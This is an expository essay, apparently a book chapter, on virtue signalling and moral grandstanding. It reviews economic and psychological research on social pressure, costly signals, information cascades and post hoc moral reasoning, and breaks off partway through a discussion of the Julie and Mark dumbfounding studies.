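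The result depends on some assumptions that often fail. Morris points out that if advisers knew the truth for certain and everyone later learned it, honesty could survive, because the decision maker could treat anyone whose advice had been false as biased. Honesty could also survive if the adviser could prove what she had seen. Nadia could show the warehouse time sheets she checked, but an adviser whose evidence is a feeling, formed over twenty years, about how a shelter is going has nothing to show. If the town had as many people who would keep the shelter open no matter what as people who would close it, neither recommendation would necessarily make an adviser look worse. A well-meaning adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to go on telling it.

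Concern for reputation also has benefits in the model. Biased advisers sometimes give less biased advice so that they will be trusted later, and the decision maker sometimes learns whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the parameter values, so his model gives no reason to ignore what people's statements suggest about them.

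*Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022) models a different source of pressure, in which listeners may attack speakers who challenge accepted beliefs. Speakers in this model censor themselves only if there is some chance that a listener gains directly from attacking a dissenter. Removing the rewards for attacking people would not help Morris's adviser, because her listener wants good advice and does not attack her.

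### Students' public and private answers

When people exaggerate or soften their views, listeners don't necessarily lose information. Readers of recommendation letters know that faint praise is bad news. If every student exaggerated her support for a policy by two points out of ten, anyone who knew this could subtract two. Whether social pressure destroys information in practice therefore has to be measured, and Braghieri (2024) measured it among Californian students in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*.

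He begins with a model in which a student chooses what to say by weighing esteem against the discomfort of misreporting her view:

payoff = ς × s × r × E(π | x) − c(x, π)

Here π is the student's private opinion and x is the opinion she states, both on a scale where higher numbers mean more esteem. E(π | x) is the opinion that listeners will, on average, think she holds after hearing x. The topic's sensitivity is s, the share of the audience that will hear her is r, and how much she cares what they think is ς (sigma). The last term, c(x, π), is the discomfort of saying x while believing π, which is zero if she says what she thinks.

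If students' sensitivity to disapproval and the audience are small enough, everyone is truthful. Above a certain point, some students overstate their opinions, always in the approved direction. Listeners can then lose information in two ways. In "pooling", students with different opinions give the same approved answer. In "scrambling", students overstate by different amounts because some mind disapproval more than others. If one student believes 8 and says 8, while another believes 5 but says 8 because she dreads disapproval, listeners can't recover both opinions by subtracting a fixed amount.

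The experiment included 1,699 students in three waves, two at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2019 and 2022, and one at the San Diego campus in 2023. Each student rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. The sensitive statements were about issues such as removing Confederate statues, paying reparations for slavery and using trigger warnings in class. Five other statements, on subjects such as import tariffs and school uniforms, served as a comparison. In a separate survey, students had said which answers their campus found more acceptable.

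A random half of the students, roughly, read that nobody would be able to connect their answers with them. The rest read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that they need not give their names because the laboratory already had them. In San Diego the next screen displayed the student's own first and last name. (In the first wave, at least, Braghieri removed the names before sharing anything.)

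The students who expected an audience gave more socially acceptable answers on the sensitive statements. The shift was modest, at 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations across the eight sensitive statements common to all three waves, depending on which statement Braghieri left out as a check. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread.) On the ten-point scale, the shift ranged from 0.11 points for a statement on illegal immigration to 0.33 for one on racial microaggressions. For most statements, the shift would not be convincing on its own. Answers on the comparison statements hardly changed.

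To find out whether listeners lost information, Braghieri checked how well the students' answers predicted two things the treatment had not affected. Before assigning the students to groups, he had asked about their politics and how much of a sum of money they would give to a charity connected with one of the statements, if a lottery picked them to receive the money. The private group's answers predicted both better. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, puts the public statements at 30 to 50 per cent less informative. That figure refers to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

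A small average shift could have such a large effect because Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, so their public answers resembled those of Democrats. In a working paper on the first wave alone, Braghieri (2021) reported that the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. He attributed most of the lost information in that wave to scrambling. The first wave also included an open question about whether students may disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. About 30 per cent of the private group found this acceptable, and the share was around ten percentage points higher in the public group. Answers containing the phrase "freedom of speech" were five times as likely to come from the private group.

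Another 656 students tried to guess the results. Unless something prompted them to think about social pressure, they tended to take their peers' public answers at face value, so they lost more information than a sophisticated listener would. In the first wave, forecasters predicted the average shift fairly well but misjudged who shifted. Most didn't see that the shift depended on students' politics, and many expected larger shifts among men and white students.

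The experiment measures what listeners can learn about students' opinions, not about right and wrong. A student's private view on reparations may be as ill-considered as her public one. The private answers may not be entirely candid either, but the comparison only requires that students give them under less pressure. Still, listeners need to know what other people's judgement is before they can learn from it, and the public answers made that harder to find out.

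### Tweets about racial justice

Twitter posts have a much larger audience than survey answers. In *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe (2022) studied 18,514 American academics on Twitter, none of them Black. They classed about 62 per cent as "vocal", meaning that these academics had posted at least one tweet using terms associated with racial justice between January 2020 and March 2022. Manual checks on a sample found almost nobody using the terms to oppose the cause.

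Angeli and Lowe then emailed 11,450 of the academics, posing as students who wanted to meet about graduate study. Half the emails carried a distinctively Black name and half a distinctively white one. Silent academics were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one. Vocal academics were 1.9 points more likely to, though this difference was less certain. So the tweets predicted conduct, even among academics of similar politics, field and rank.

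The tweets were better predictors when there was less pressure to post them. In the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, academics were under strong pressure to speak, and a great many did. Angeli and Lowe tried to predict academics' replies from their tweets in that period and from their tweets several months later, and only the later tweets helped. Retweets also helped, while original posts did not, even though they take more effort to write. Angeli and Lowe attribute this to the fact that a retweet mostly draws attention to somebody else, so it does less for the sharer's reputation.

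We would expect this pattern from the likelihood ratio. When nearly everyone is posting, a displayer is almost as likely to post as someone who cares, so a reader learns little from any one post. Angeli and Lowe acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. They stopped sending emails early, after an economist announced on Twitter that he suspected an experiment. They also had to infer the effect of pressure by comparing periods and kinds of tweet that may have differed in other ways. In a separate study of 1,704 Americans who were not academics, people who retweeted a civil rights organisation gave it 53 per cent more money in private than people who didn't. The retweets appeared somewhat less informative than private statements of support, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

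Angeli and Lowe also asked 1,752 graduate students to predict the results of the email experiment. About half thought the tweets would reveal almost nothing, which was too cynical. Braghieri's forecasters, by contrast, tended to trust public statements too much.

### Signals that cost something

Statements that are easy to make lose their value as evidence when displayers copy them, so people look for signals that displayers won't copy. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as this kind of signal. A weak bird would struggle to grow and carry such a tail, so the tail is good evidence of strength. Levy gives the example of a gazelle that leaps straight up in front of a predator. Only a fit gazelle can do this vigorously, so the predator may look for easier prey.

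For a signal to separate sincere people from pretenders, the benefit of being believed has to be large enough to cover the sincere person's cost but too small to cover the pretender's:

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the pretender

Suppose the town's good opinion is worth £100 to anyone who earns it, and Joan will believe that people care about the homeless if they spend twelve Saturdays washing up at a shelter. Someone who does care likes being useful there, so giving up the Saturdays is like losing £60. A pretender finds every hour tedious, so for them it is like losing £150. The sincere person gains £40 overall by volunteering and the pretender would lose £50, so only sincere people volunteer, and Joan can believe that the volunteers do care.

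A signal can stop working when the reward for being believed rises. If volunteers start getting seats on the council and being believed is worth £200, the pretender gains £50 by washing up, and Joan no longer knows who cares. Even without the seats, the signal only works if it demands a greater sacrifice from pretenders than from people who care. If Joan asks for a donation that is an £80 sacrifice for everybody, everybody gives, and if it is a £120 sacrifice for everybody, nobody does, so she learns nothing either way. A fixed sum can even mislead her, since a rich pretender may part with £80 more easily than a poor person who cares a great deal.

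Morris explains why burdens of this kind work when reputation alone does not. In his cheap-talk model, only the risk of causing a bad decision deters a well-meaning adviser from falsely giving the popular answer. As more advisers give that answer, the decision maker gives it less weight, so a false answer does less harm and the risk deters her less, whereas washing up is just as tedious however many other people volunteer.

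He also describes how costly signals can do damage. An adviser who is allowed to make the decision herself can prove that she isn't biased by doing something no biased person would tolerate. If Joan's adviser controlled the budget, she might spend far more on the shelter than she herself thinks sensible. This would show everyone that she was well-meaning, but it wouldn't stop people from being robbed while they slept there.

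In *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether people can show they are trustworthy by paying to punish wrongdoers. In their game, a bystander saw one player treat another selfishly and could give up some of her own money to punish the selfish player. Another player, who knew what the bystander had done, then chose how much money to entrust to her, and the bystander chose how much to return. Players entrusted more to bystanders who had punished, and this trust was justified, because those bystanders returned more.

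Jordan and colleagues propose that punishing others is a smaller net loss for trustworthy people, since whatever makes being trustworthy benefit them may also reward them for deterring selfishness. In another version of the game, the bystander could help the victim directly. Bystanders then punished less, and because helping was the better signal, punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness and other players treated it as one. The game shows that paying to condemn selfishness can be evidence of being unselfish with money, but not that the same holds for people who condemn strangers online without paying anything.

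However, people do seem to treat condemnation as evidence of how the speaker behaves, even when it requires no sacrifice. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan and colleagues found that people thought someone who condemned a wrong was less likely to commit it. Condemning the wrong was even more convincing than saying "I don't do that". This helps to explain why people dislike hypocrites so much. On Jordan's account, a hypocrite's condemnation is a false signal about their own conduct. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who falsely claimed to behave well, but they did not think badly of those who condemned something while admitting that they did it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not earn the same leniency. So people seem to object more to the false impression than to the weakness of will.

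That dislike can make it risky to condemn something you do yourself. Suppose anyone who condemns fare-dodging gains £100 worth of respect, but a fare-dodger who does so has a three in ten chance of being exposed and losing £400 worth. Her expected loss is £120, more than the £100 she gains, so she is better off saying nothing. An honest passenger can condemn fare-dodging without risk, provided that nobody accuses her falsely. The signal fails if exposure is unlikely, which is one reason to trust condemnation less from strangers whose conduct nobody will see.

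The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a related signal in *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009). People learn most of what they believe from others, so anyone who professes a belief without holding it can manipulate them. Henrich argues that learners protect themselves by watching for actions the speaker would have reason to avoid if she didn't believe what she was saying. He calls these actions credibility-enhancing displays. A woman who says that a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it is more persuasive than one who only says so.

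The display need not be a burden to someone sincere. A person who believes that the mushroom is safe sees no risk in eating it, whereas a peacock has to carry his tail around even if he really is strong. Levy gives the example of an animal that ignores a nearby intruder. This shows the rest of its group that it doesn't think the intruder is dangerous, because it would be at risk itself if it were wrong.

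Levy thinks much religious practice shows both a willingness to sacrifice and sincere belief. Fasting and giving away a tenth of one's income are real sacrifices, and few people would make them without believing there was some point. Other members can take them as evidence that a person will keep the group's rules, which is useful when cooperating with someone who could make off with the money. Membership of the Society of Friends helped Quakers trust one another in this way, which is one explanation for the success of their businesses early in the industrial revolution. Levy suggests that public moral talk took over some of this role as societies became more secular. The comparison is weaker for talk that requires no sacrifice, though such talk may still be informative in a small group whose members remember who said what and how they behaved afterwards.

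### Commitment and correctness

Costly signals restore information about the speaker. They show that she means what she says, or that she will keep to a code, but Joan also wants to know whether to close the shelter. Suppose half the town's campaigners want it closed and half want it kept open, and one in five on each side would give up their weekends for the cause. When Joan sees a campaigner out in the rain on a Saturday, she can be fairly sure he believes in his cause. But she was just as likely to see such devotion from the other side, so the likelihood ratio for whether the shelter should close is 1, and her belief about that should not change.

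Karl was willing to be disliked for defending the warehouse deductions, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but he was still wrong about the wages. People have fasted, given away their money and died for religious doctrines that contradict one another, so at least some of them did so for something false. If Henrich is right about how people learn, their sacrifices also helped the false doctrines spread, because onlookers took the sacrifices as a reason to believe.

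People's sacrifices can be indirect evidence that they are right when the people who sacrifice more also tend to know more. If the people who have worked in the shelter are both the most likely to know what happens there and the most likely to give up their weekends over it, Joan should give some weight to which side they are on. Their view deserves that weight because of their experience, so she would do better to ask them about it than to count the weekends they give up.

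By eating the mushroom, the woman shows onlookers that she believes it is safe, and if she is well the next morning, they also have evidence that she was right. Joan can partly check whether her advisers are right by asking the shelter's residents how many people have robbed or beaten them, and by finding out whether the rented rooms are any safer. But her advisers may also disagree about how to weigh the residents' safety against their wish to stay where their friends are, and she can't learn who is right about that from how much either side volunteers.

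## Does virtue signalling damage moral discussion?

Joan could allow for her advisers' wish to look good by giving their advice less weight. Tosi and Warmke think the harm goes further, because when many people use moral talk to win approval, moral discussion gets worse for everybody, including those who only want to know whether the shelter should close. Levy disagrees, and argues in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021) that the practice usually does more good than harm.

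### What grandstanding looks like

The term "grandstanding" comes from sport. An 1888 book on baseball describes the "grand stand player", who makes a difficult catch and then rolls about on the field for the benefit of the spectators. In Tosi and Warmke's account of moral grandstanding, the speaker wants others to think her morally respectable (the recognition desire) and says or writes something to satisfy that desire (the grandstanding expression). She may want to seem merely decent or exceptionally good, and her audience may be her own side, her opponents or anyone who will listen. The desire counts if she would be disappointed to find that nobody thought well of her as a result.

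Tosi and Warmke mean this as a description of typical cases, not a strict definition. They allow that a newcomer might copy grandstanders because she thinks that is how people discuss morality, and so might, in a sense, grandstand without wanting admiration.

They list five forms that grandstanding often takes. All five could turn up on the warehouse message board.

| Form | What the speaker does | On the message board |
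|---|---|---|
| Piling on | Repeats what others have said, to be counted on the right side | An eighth person writes that the deductions are theft |
| Ramping up | Makes a stronger claim than the last speaker | One person wants the manager warned, the next wants him sacked, and another wants him in prison |
| Trumping up | Insists on a moral problem where there is none | Someone calls the new parking signs an insult to the night shift |
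| Excessive emotion | Displays more outrage or grief than the case deserves | Someone reports having to lie down after seeing a payslip |
| Claims of self-evidence | Treats doubt as a moral defect | Someone refuses to speak to anyone who asks whether there was a break |

People can show these symptoms for other reasons. Tosi and Warmke accept that someone may make a stronger claim than the last speaker because she thinks the facts support it. Nadia could ask for a prosecution after reading the law on wages. Some forms, such as trumping up, involve a mistake by definition, but people can make that mistake without wanting admiration.

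Tosi and Warmke explain ramping up by social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against others. Suppose a man thinks of himself as the person in the office who cares most about the workers. He was going to ask for the manager to get a written warning, but a colleague has just asked for the manager to be sacked. If he still asks for a warning, he will look, even to himself, as if he cares less than she does. So he demands that the firm call the police, which gives her the same reason to demand something stronger.

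### The case against grandstanding

Tosi and Warmke say that public moral discussion is meant to improve people's moral beliefs or make the world morally better. They think grandstanding interferes with this in three ways. It makes people cynical, because once they notice how often speakers want admiration, they start to suspect everyone. It wears out moral outrage, so people find it harder to recognise an injustice by the anger it causes or to feel angry when they should. And it polarises groups, because members move to more extreme views as they try to outdo each other.

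Tosi and Warmke also think that grandstanders wrong the people they speak to. A moral discussion is useful because most participants try to get the answer right. A grandstander benefits from their effort while using the discussion to promote herself. Tosi and Warmke call this free riding, and the objection applies even to a single boastful post that has no measurable effect. They add that it is self-absorbed to turn a serious injustice into a contest over who minds it most.

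The predictions about cynicism, exhaustion and polarisation are plausible, but in 2016 Tosi and Warmke supported them mainly with general findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to overestimate how self-serving others are. They admit that they may be too cynical and that grandstanders sometimes do good, for example by drawing attention to a cause that needs it or giving a divided group something to unite around.

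Tosi and Warmke's most important objection is that the radical views people reach by competing for attention are "unlikely to be true". Someone who adopts whatever view will impress her friends would change her view if her friends changed, even if nothing about the case did, just as Tom's advice about Mr Ellis depended on the doctor's politics.

That claim is too strong. A process that ignores the facts gives no reason to believe its results, but it does not always lead away from the truth. If the members of an eighteenth-century debating club had competed to condemn the slave trade most harshly, they would have moved closer to the truth. The objection does establish that an observer who knew only that the club had ramped up its view would have learned nothing about the slave trade.

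### Levy's defence

Levy thinks people who move towards their group's opinion are responding to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a belief's source is, rather than ignoring evidence. Fanciullo and Hill describe the two everyday cases he relies on. In one, a visitor asks a stranger the way to the station and sets off if he answers confidently, but asks somebody else if he hesitates. In the other, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. Anika gets $43 and Bindi gets $45. Each should be less sure of her own figure, and if several other diners also get $43, Bindi should probably accept that figure.

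So it can be rational to consider how confident people are and how many of them agree. Levy argues that virtue signallers provide both kinds of information, because people who pile on show how many hold a view and people who express outrage show how sure they are of it. On his account, a listener who moves towards the majority view on abortion is doing what Bindi should do about the bill.

Levy also thinks that deliberation is only one function of moral talk. People also use it to show which norms they are committed to, so that others can find reliable partners and hold them to their word. Like religious fasting, such talk could be valuable even if it taught nobody anything new about right and wrong. He points out that outrage is fairly hard to fake when it comes with a flushed face, though this helps less with online posts.

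He says the argument about evidence holds only if virtue signallers are honest on the whole, meaning that their outrage reflects how bad they think the wrong is and their agreement reflects what they believe. But honesty is not enough, because honest people can copy each other.

### How much agreement is worth

Levy discusses this problem using an urn example. In a standard version, a host hides one of two equally likely urns behind a screen. The "red" urn contains two red balls and one blue, and the "blue" urn contains two blue and one red. The guests take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. They want only to be right.

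Grace draws a red ball and says "red", and then Bill does the same. (If his ball had been blue, the evidence would have been even, and we can suppose he would have said "blue".) Then Carmen draws a blue ball. She can work out that Grace and Bill both saw red, and two reds against one blue make the red urn twice as likely, so she says "red" too. The next guest, Dev, realises that Carmen would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her. Like Carmen, he has only the first two red balls and his own to go on, so he also says "red" whatever he draws, and so does everyone after him.

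This is an information cascade, in which people reasonably follow those who spoke earlier, so the group never learns the later speakers' own evidence. Suppose a latecomer arrives after twenty guests have said "red". If each guest had drawn a red ball and reported it, the odds in favour of the red urn would be 2^20 to 1, or more than a million to one. But only Grace's and Bill's announcements depended on what they drew, so the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

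Groups that play this game settle on the wrong urn one time in five. A guest who relied only on her own ball would be wrong one time in three, so Levy is right that the group's agreement is some evidence of the right answer. But if twenty-one guests wrote down their guesses without conferring, the majority would be wrong only about one time in eighteen.

The same arithmetic applies to the message board, where Owen called the deductions theft because the six people above him had. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the charge is true, and that anyone who judges the charge independently is right six times in ten. Each independent verdict of theft multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a copied verdict does not change them.

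| People who judged for themselves | People who copied | Reader's belief that the charge is true |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 |

The reader sees seven posts in every row. People seldom copy each other so completely. Owen, for example, might have kept quiet if the charge had seemed absurd to him. If he would have joined in 95% of the time when the charge was true and 80% of the time when it was false, his post would multiply the odds that it was true by about 1.2, which is some evidence but less than he would have provided by looking at a payslip.

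The guests in the urn game were neither vain nor insincere, so cascades can happen without virtue signalling. But a desire for approval can make them harder to stop. Suppose a later guest is allowed three draws and gets three blue balls. Her evidence outweighs Grace's and Bill's, so if she wants to be right, she will say "blue" and give the guests after her a reason to reconsider. If she mainly wants the other guests to like her, she may say "red". Social pressure to self-censor would therefore keep some mistaken cascades going after someone has found the evidence against them.

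### Are signallers like people checking a bill?

Fanciullo and Hill accept Levy's claims about the station and the restaurant but deny that virtue signalling is similar. The diners work separately, whereas signallers often speak up once they know what most of their group thinks, so a listener who counts every voice counts some of the evidence twice. It is as if all the diners had used the same calculator, which might be broken. The diners also express only as much confidence as they have, while someone who wants to impress has a reason to sound surer than she is.

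Fanciullo and Hill's other objection is that the diners want the truth and the signaller wants recognition. They imagine a restaurant where the people called in to check the bill will receive a share of the tips, and so earn more if the total is higher. Nobody should trust those people's arithmetic, but their motive is money rather than recognition. Someone who wanted the table to admire her arithmetic would have good reason to add carefully, because her friends could check the sum. So a desire for recognition is bad for accuracy mainly when the audience rewards something else or can't tell whether the speaker is right. Moral audiences are often in that position, so the objection still mostly holds.

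They say a sincere virtue signaller can still deserve trust, and how much depends on the evidence and arguments she offers. But they argue that listeners, who usually don't know who is sincere, have to trust everyone less when signalling is common, including people who worked the matter out for themselves.

### Westra on moral progress

Even if Fanciullo and Hill are right about evidence, virtue signalling could still improve the world, because people often keep doing things they already believe are wrong. Westra bases his defence on this possibility, using the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. On that account, people follow a norm on condition that they believe most people who matter to them follow it and most of those people think people ought to follow it. For example, someone joins a bus queue less because of her own opinion of queues than because everyone else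 is queuing and would be annoyed if she didn't.

A norm can therefore persist after everyone has stopped believing in it. Westra gives the example of duelling, which he takes from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. British gentlemen had long known the legal, religious and moral arguments against it. The night before he was killed in a duel, one man wrote in his will that he was taking an irreligious step to comply with the customs of a wicked world. According to Appiah, gentlemen stopped duelling when it came to seem vulgar, partly because the popular press had begun to ridicule them.

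Virtue signallers can help to change social norms. When someone condemns an act to make herself look good, she also tells her audience which acts she thinks people should be ashamed of. If enough people do this, the audience revises its beliefs about what others expect. In Westra's account, sincere campaigners introduce a standard, virtue signallers spread it because doing so makes them look good, and a much larger public begins to conform. He thinks this happened with "flight-shaming", the campaign to make frequent flying embarrassing because of its effect on the climate. He notes that air travel and attitudes to it changed in several countries during the campaign, but this doesn't show how much of the change the campaign caused, let alone how much its virtue signallers did.

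People who change their behaviour in this way have not improved their moral beliefs. Westra replies that better beliefs may follow. Someone who already had doubts about flying can act on them without seeming odd, someone who had a motive to ignore the arguments may now listen, and a child who grows up hearing adults criticise flying may come to believe the criticism even if the adults did not.

Westra also thinks that audiences keep signallers in check. In the spring of 2020, when companies and public figures declared their support for Black Lives Matter, people on social media replied with evidence of their earlier racist conduct and the question "This you?" Speakers who make wild claims risk looking foolish in much the same way. Westra concedes that this works less well between hostile groups, because a signaller may not care what her opponents think of her, and her own side may not want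 to check. He answers with studies in which people who deliberated more were better at spotting false news headlines, whichever side the headlines favoured. It is less clear that deliberation also protects people from exaggerated moral claims, which, unlike headlines, nobody can look up.

Fanciullo and Hill reply that these benefits come from norm signalling, their name for expressing commitment to a norm whether or not one wants to be admired for it. Someone who condemned flying with the same conviction as a virtue signaller, but didn't care what people thought of her, would spread the norm equally well. They make the same reply to Levy, since her statement would also provide just as much higher-order evidence and show her commitments just as clearly.

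This reply to Westra is incomplete, because the wish to impress others can still recruit people who are needed to change a norm. Westra's point is that too few people have pure motives to change one by themselves. Fanciullo and Hill grant that this may be so and add a better argument, that virtue signallers can speed up moral decline in the same way as moral progress. They imagine a group of hunters and gun owners after a school shooting, some of whom are becoming open to stricter checks on buyers. Then one member, hoping to impress the rest, says that any new restriction is a step towards confiscation, and another outdoes him by demanding an end to all restrictions. Readers who disagree with Fanciullo and Hill about guns can substitute another example.

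As Fanciullo and Hill say, whether the good changes outweigh the bad is an empirical question, and neither they nor Westra tries to count the changes. Fanciullo and Hill think it would be lucky if people who follow their group's approval ended up with better norms overall. Their doubt seems reasonable, though Westra could reply that he relies on sincere campaigners to choose the standard and on signallers only to spread it. His defence then works where the campaigners have good judgement and the audience rewards people for agreeing with them.

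### What listeners can do about it

If grandstanding does harm, discouraging it would help. Tosi and Warmke hope that discussing the practice will help discourage it, since people who know about grandstanding will be slower to admire it and others will then have less to gain from it. But this requires listeners to withhold admiration from the people who are actually grandstanding.

Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, doubt that listeners can tell who is grandstanding. Grandstanders try to sound like people who care, so it is hard to identify them by their words. The usual clues to motive, such as a person's history and the conversation she was having, are often missing online, where a post written for a few friends also reaches cousins and former colleagues. People also interpret their opponents' behaviour uncharitably. In one of their examples,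 a man from a family that cares about the environment reads several alarming articles and posts about it in anger. His brother-in-law decides that he is posting to get attention.

People can make such mistakes even about people on their own side. In another example, a woman who supports Black Lives Matter gives money and writes to officials but rarely posts, because Black friends have told her that actions matter more than words. She suspects that a colleague who posts constantly does nothing else for the cause. The colleague also gives money and writes to officials in private, and she posts because her own Black friends have told her that silence is complicity.

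Flowerree and Satta therefore propose that, by default, people should avoid concluding that someone else is grandstanding. They allow exceptions, most plausibly when the listener knows the speaker very well. Even if the speaker is vain, listeners should answer the claim and the reasons given for it instead of guessing at motives. Listeners don't owe this to trolls and others who are plainly insincere, but Flowerree and Satta say that is because such speakers are insincere, not because they are vain.

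Their advice suits someone who can assess the reasons herself. A listener who has to rely partly on how many people agree also needs to know whether those people judged independently. She can often find that out without knowing their motives. Asking Ruth and Owen whether they have seen the time sheets is easier than asking whether they want to be admired, and the answer is more useful.

### Evidence from surveys and social media

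A motive that listeners can't identify is also hard for psychologists to measure. In 2019, Joshua Grubbs and colleagues, including Tosi and Warmke, tried to measure it by asking people about their own motives in six surveys, two of undergraduates and four of American adults, with between 356 and 2,519 participants in each. Their questionnaire distinguished two ways of seeking status through moral talk, trying to be looked up to (prestige) and trying to shame or silence those who disagree (dominance). Participants who reported stronger status-seeking motives also tended to report more moral and political conflict in their lives. Tosi and Warmke say the research suggests that grandstanding is relatively common, and equally so on both sides of the partisan divide.

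Levy has objected to the measure, and its questions do leave room for doubt. Someone could say that she shares her moral beliefs to inspire others because she wants them to support a good cause, whether or not they admire her for it. On the questions about dominance, someone who says that she shares her views to make opponents feel ashamed is almost saying that she gets into arguments, so it is unsurprising if she also reports more conflict.

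Even with a perfect measure, surveys like these could not show that status-seeking causes conflict. A quarrelsome temperament might lead to both, or a few bitter arguments might make people want to shame their opponents. Grubbs and colleagues questioned two of the groups again, one after a month and the other after a week. That can help show which came first, but it doesn't rule out temperament as the cause of both. The surveys also relied on participants to recognise and admit to a motive that, according to Tosi and Warmke, people often don't know they have.

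In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied what people do after receiving approval, leaving aside the question of motive. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and trained a program to detect moral outrage in them. When a user's outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual, that user tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small, with outrage rising by about 2 to 3 per cent if the feedback doubled. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to feedback, apparently because they were following the behaviour of those around them.

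The tweets alone leave other explanations open. A growing scandal could bring a user more likes on Tuesday and give her more to be angry about on Wednesday. So Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. The results again suggested that people learn to express outrage when others reward it. Together, the studies are good evidence that approval increases expressions of outrage, at least in the short term.

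This supports one step in Tosi and Warmke's argument, since people do seem to produce more of what an audience rewards. Brady and colleagues did not test the rest of the argument, which requires that the extra outrage be excessive, or that it leave people more cynical or further from the truth. Their program detected outrage without judging whether anyone deserved it, so their data would not distinguish someone whom likes encouraged to write more about stolen wages from someone who had learned that followers enjoyed being angry about parking signs.

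## Do the reasons people give produce their moral judgements?

Flowerree and Satta advise listeners to respond to the reasons a speaker gives instead of guessing at her motives. This is a good way to decide whether her claim is true. But to decide whether to trust her about the next case, a listener also has to ask whether those reasons influenced her verdict. People often reach a moral verdict first and look for reasons afterwards. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how often this happens and what follows from it.

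### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Psychologists used to study moral judgement mainly by asking people to explain themselves. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and graded how sophisticated their answers were. He thought people reached their judgements by reasoning, which could take feelings into account. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually start reasoning after they have already made the judgement.

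Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, along with a feeling of approval or disapproval, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and the reasoner is aware of at least some of its steps. He counts both as kinds of thinking, so he is not contrasting thought with emotion.

His model has six links. In one of his examples, a friend tells you how badly a man called Robert has treated her.

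1. Intuitive judgement: you feel at once that Robert was in the wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: you look for arguments to support the verdict you already have.
3. Reasoned persuasion: you offer those arguments to somebody else. If they work, Haidt thinks, it is because they trigger a new intuition in the listener.
4. Social persuasion: your friend's verdict changes yours without any argument, because people tend to agree with those they like.
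5. Reasoned judgement: you reason your way to a verdict that overrides your first intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak.
6. Private reflection: you imagine the quarrel from Robert's side and have a second intuition, which competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four links in his model account for most moral judgement. In this model, reasoning changes other people's minds more often than the reasoner's own, and someone defending a verdict is more like a lawyer defending a client than like a judge. Haidt is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he cites evidence that following intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy.

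Interviews cannot easily test the model, because a reason and a verdict can go together whichever came first. For example, Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that opponents of abortion generally believed that life begins at conception, and the researchers took this belief to explain the opposition. Haidt replies that the opposition could equally well explain the belief.

Haidt also relies on research into motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want. In one study, when people knew the views of a partner they expected to discuss an issue with, they moved towards those views before the conversation started. But *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, points out that most research on motivated reasoning is about people's judgements of themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, while people often judge wrongs in which they have no stake. The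 review still finds evidence that moral verdicts can bias later reasoning. Haidt offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told the story to about thirty students at the University of Virginia in a study they circulated in 2000 but never published in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also considered Heinz's theft and a story about cannibalism, and the experimenters asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

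An interviewer argued against every reason the students gave for condemning the siblings. The share who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 per cent to 32 per cent. Many of those who still condemned them ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

The interviewer's replies assumed that nobody came to any harm, because the story said so. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) checked whether people believed this by having 24 students rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them (20).

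Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so they seemed dumbfounded. But all 21 expected bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, all 17 agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to give them up, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

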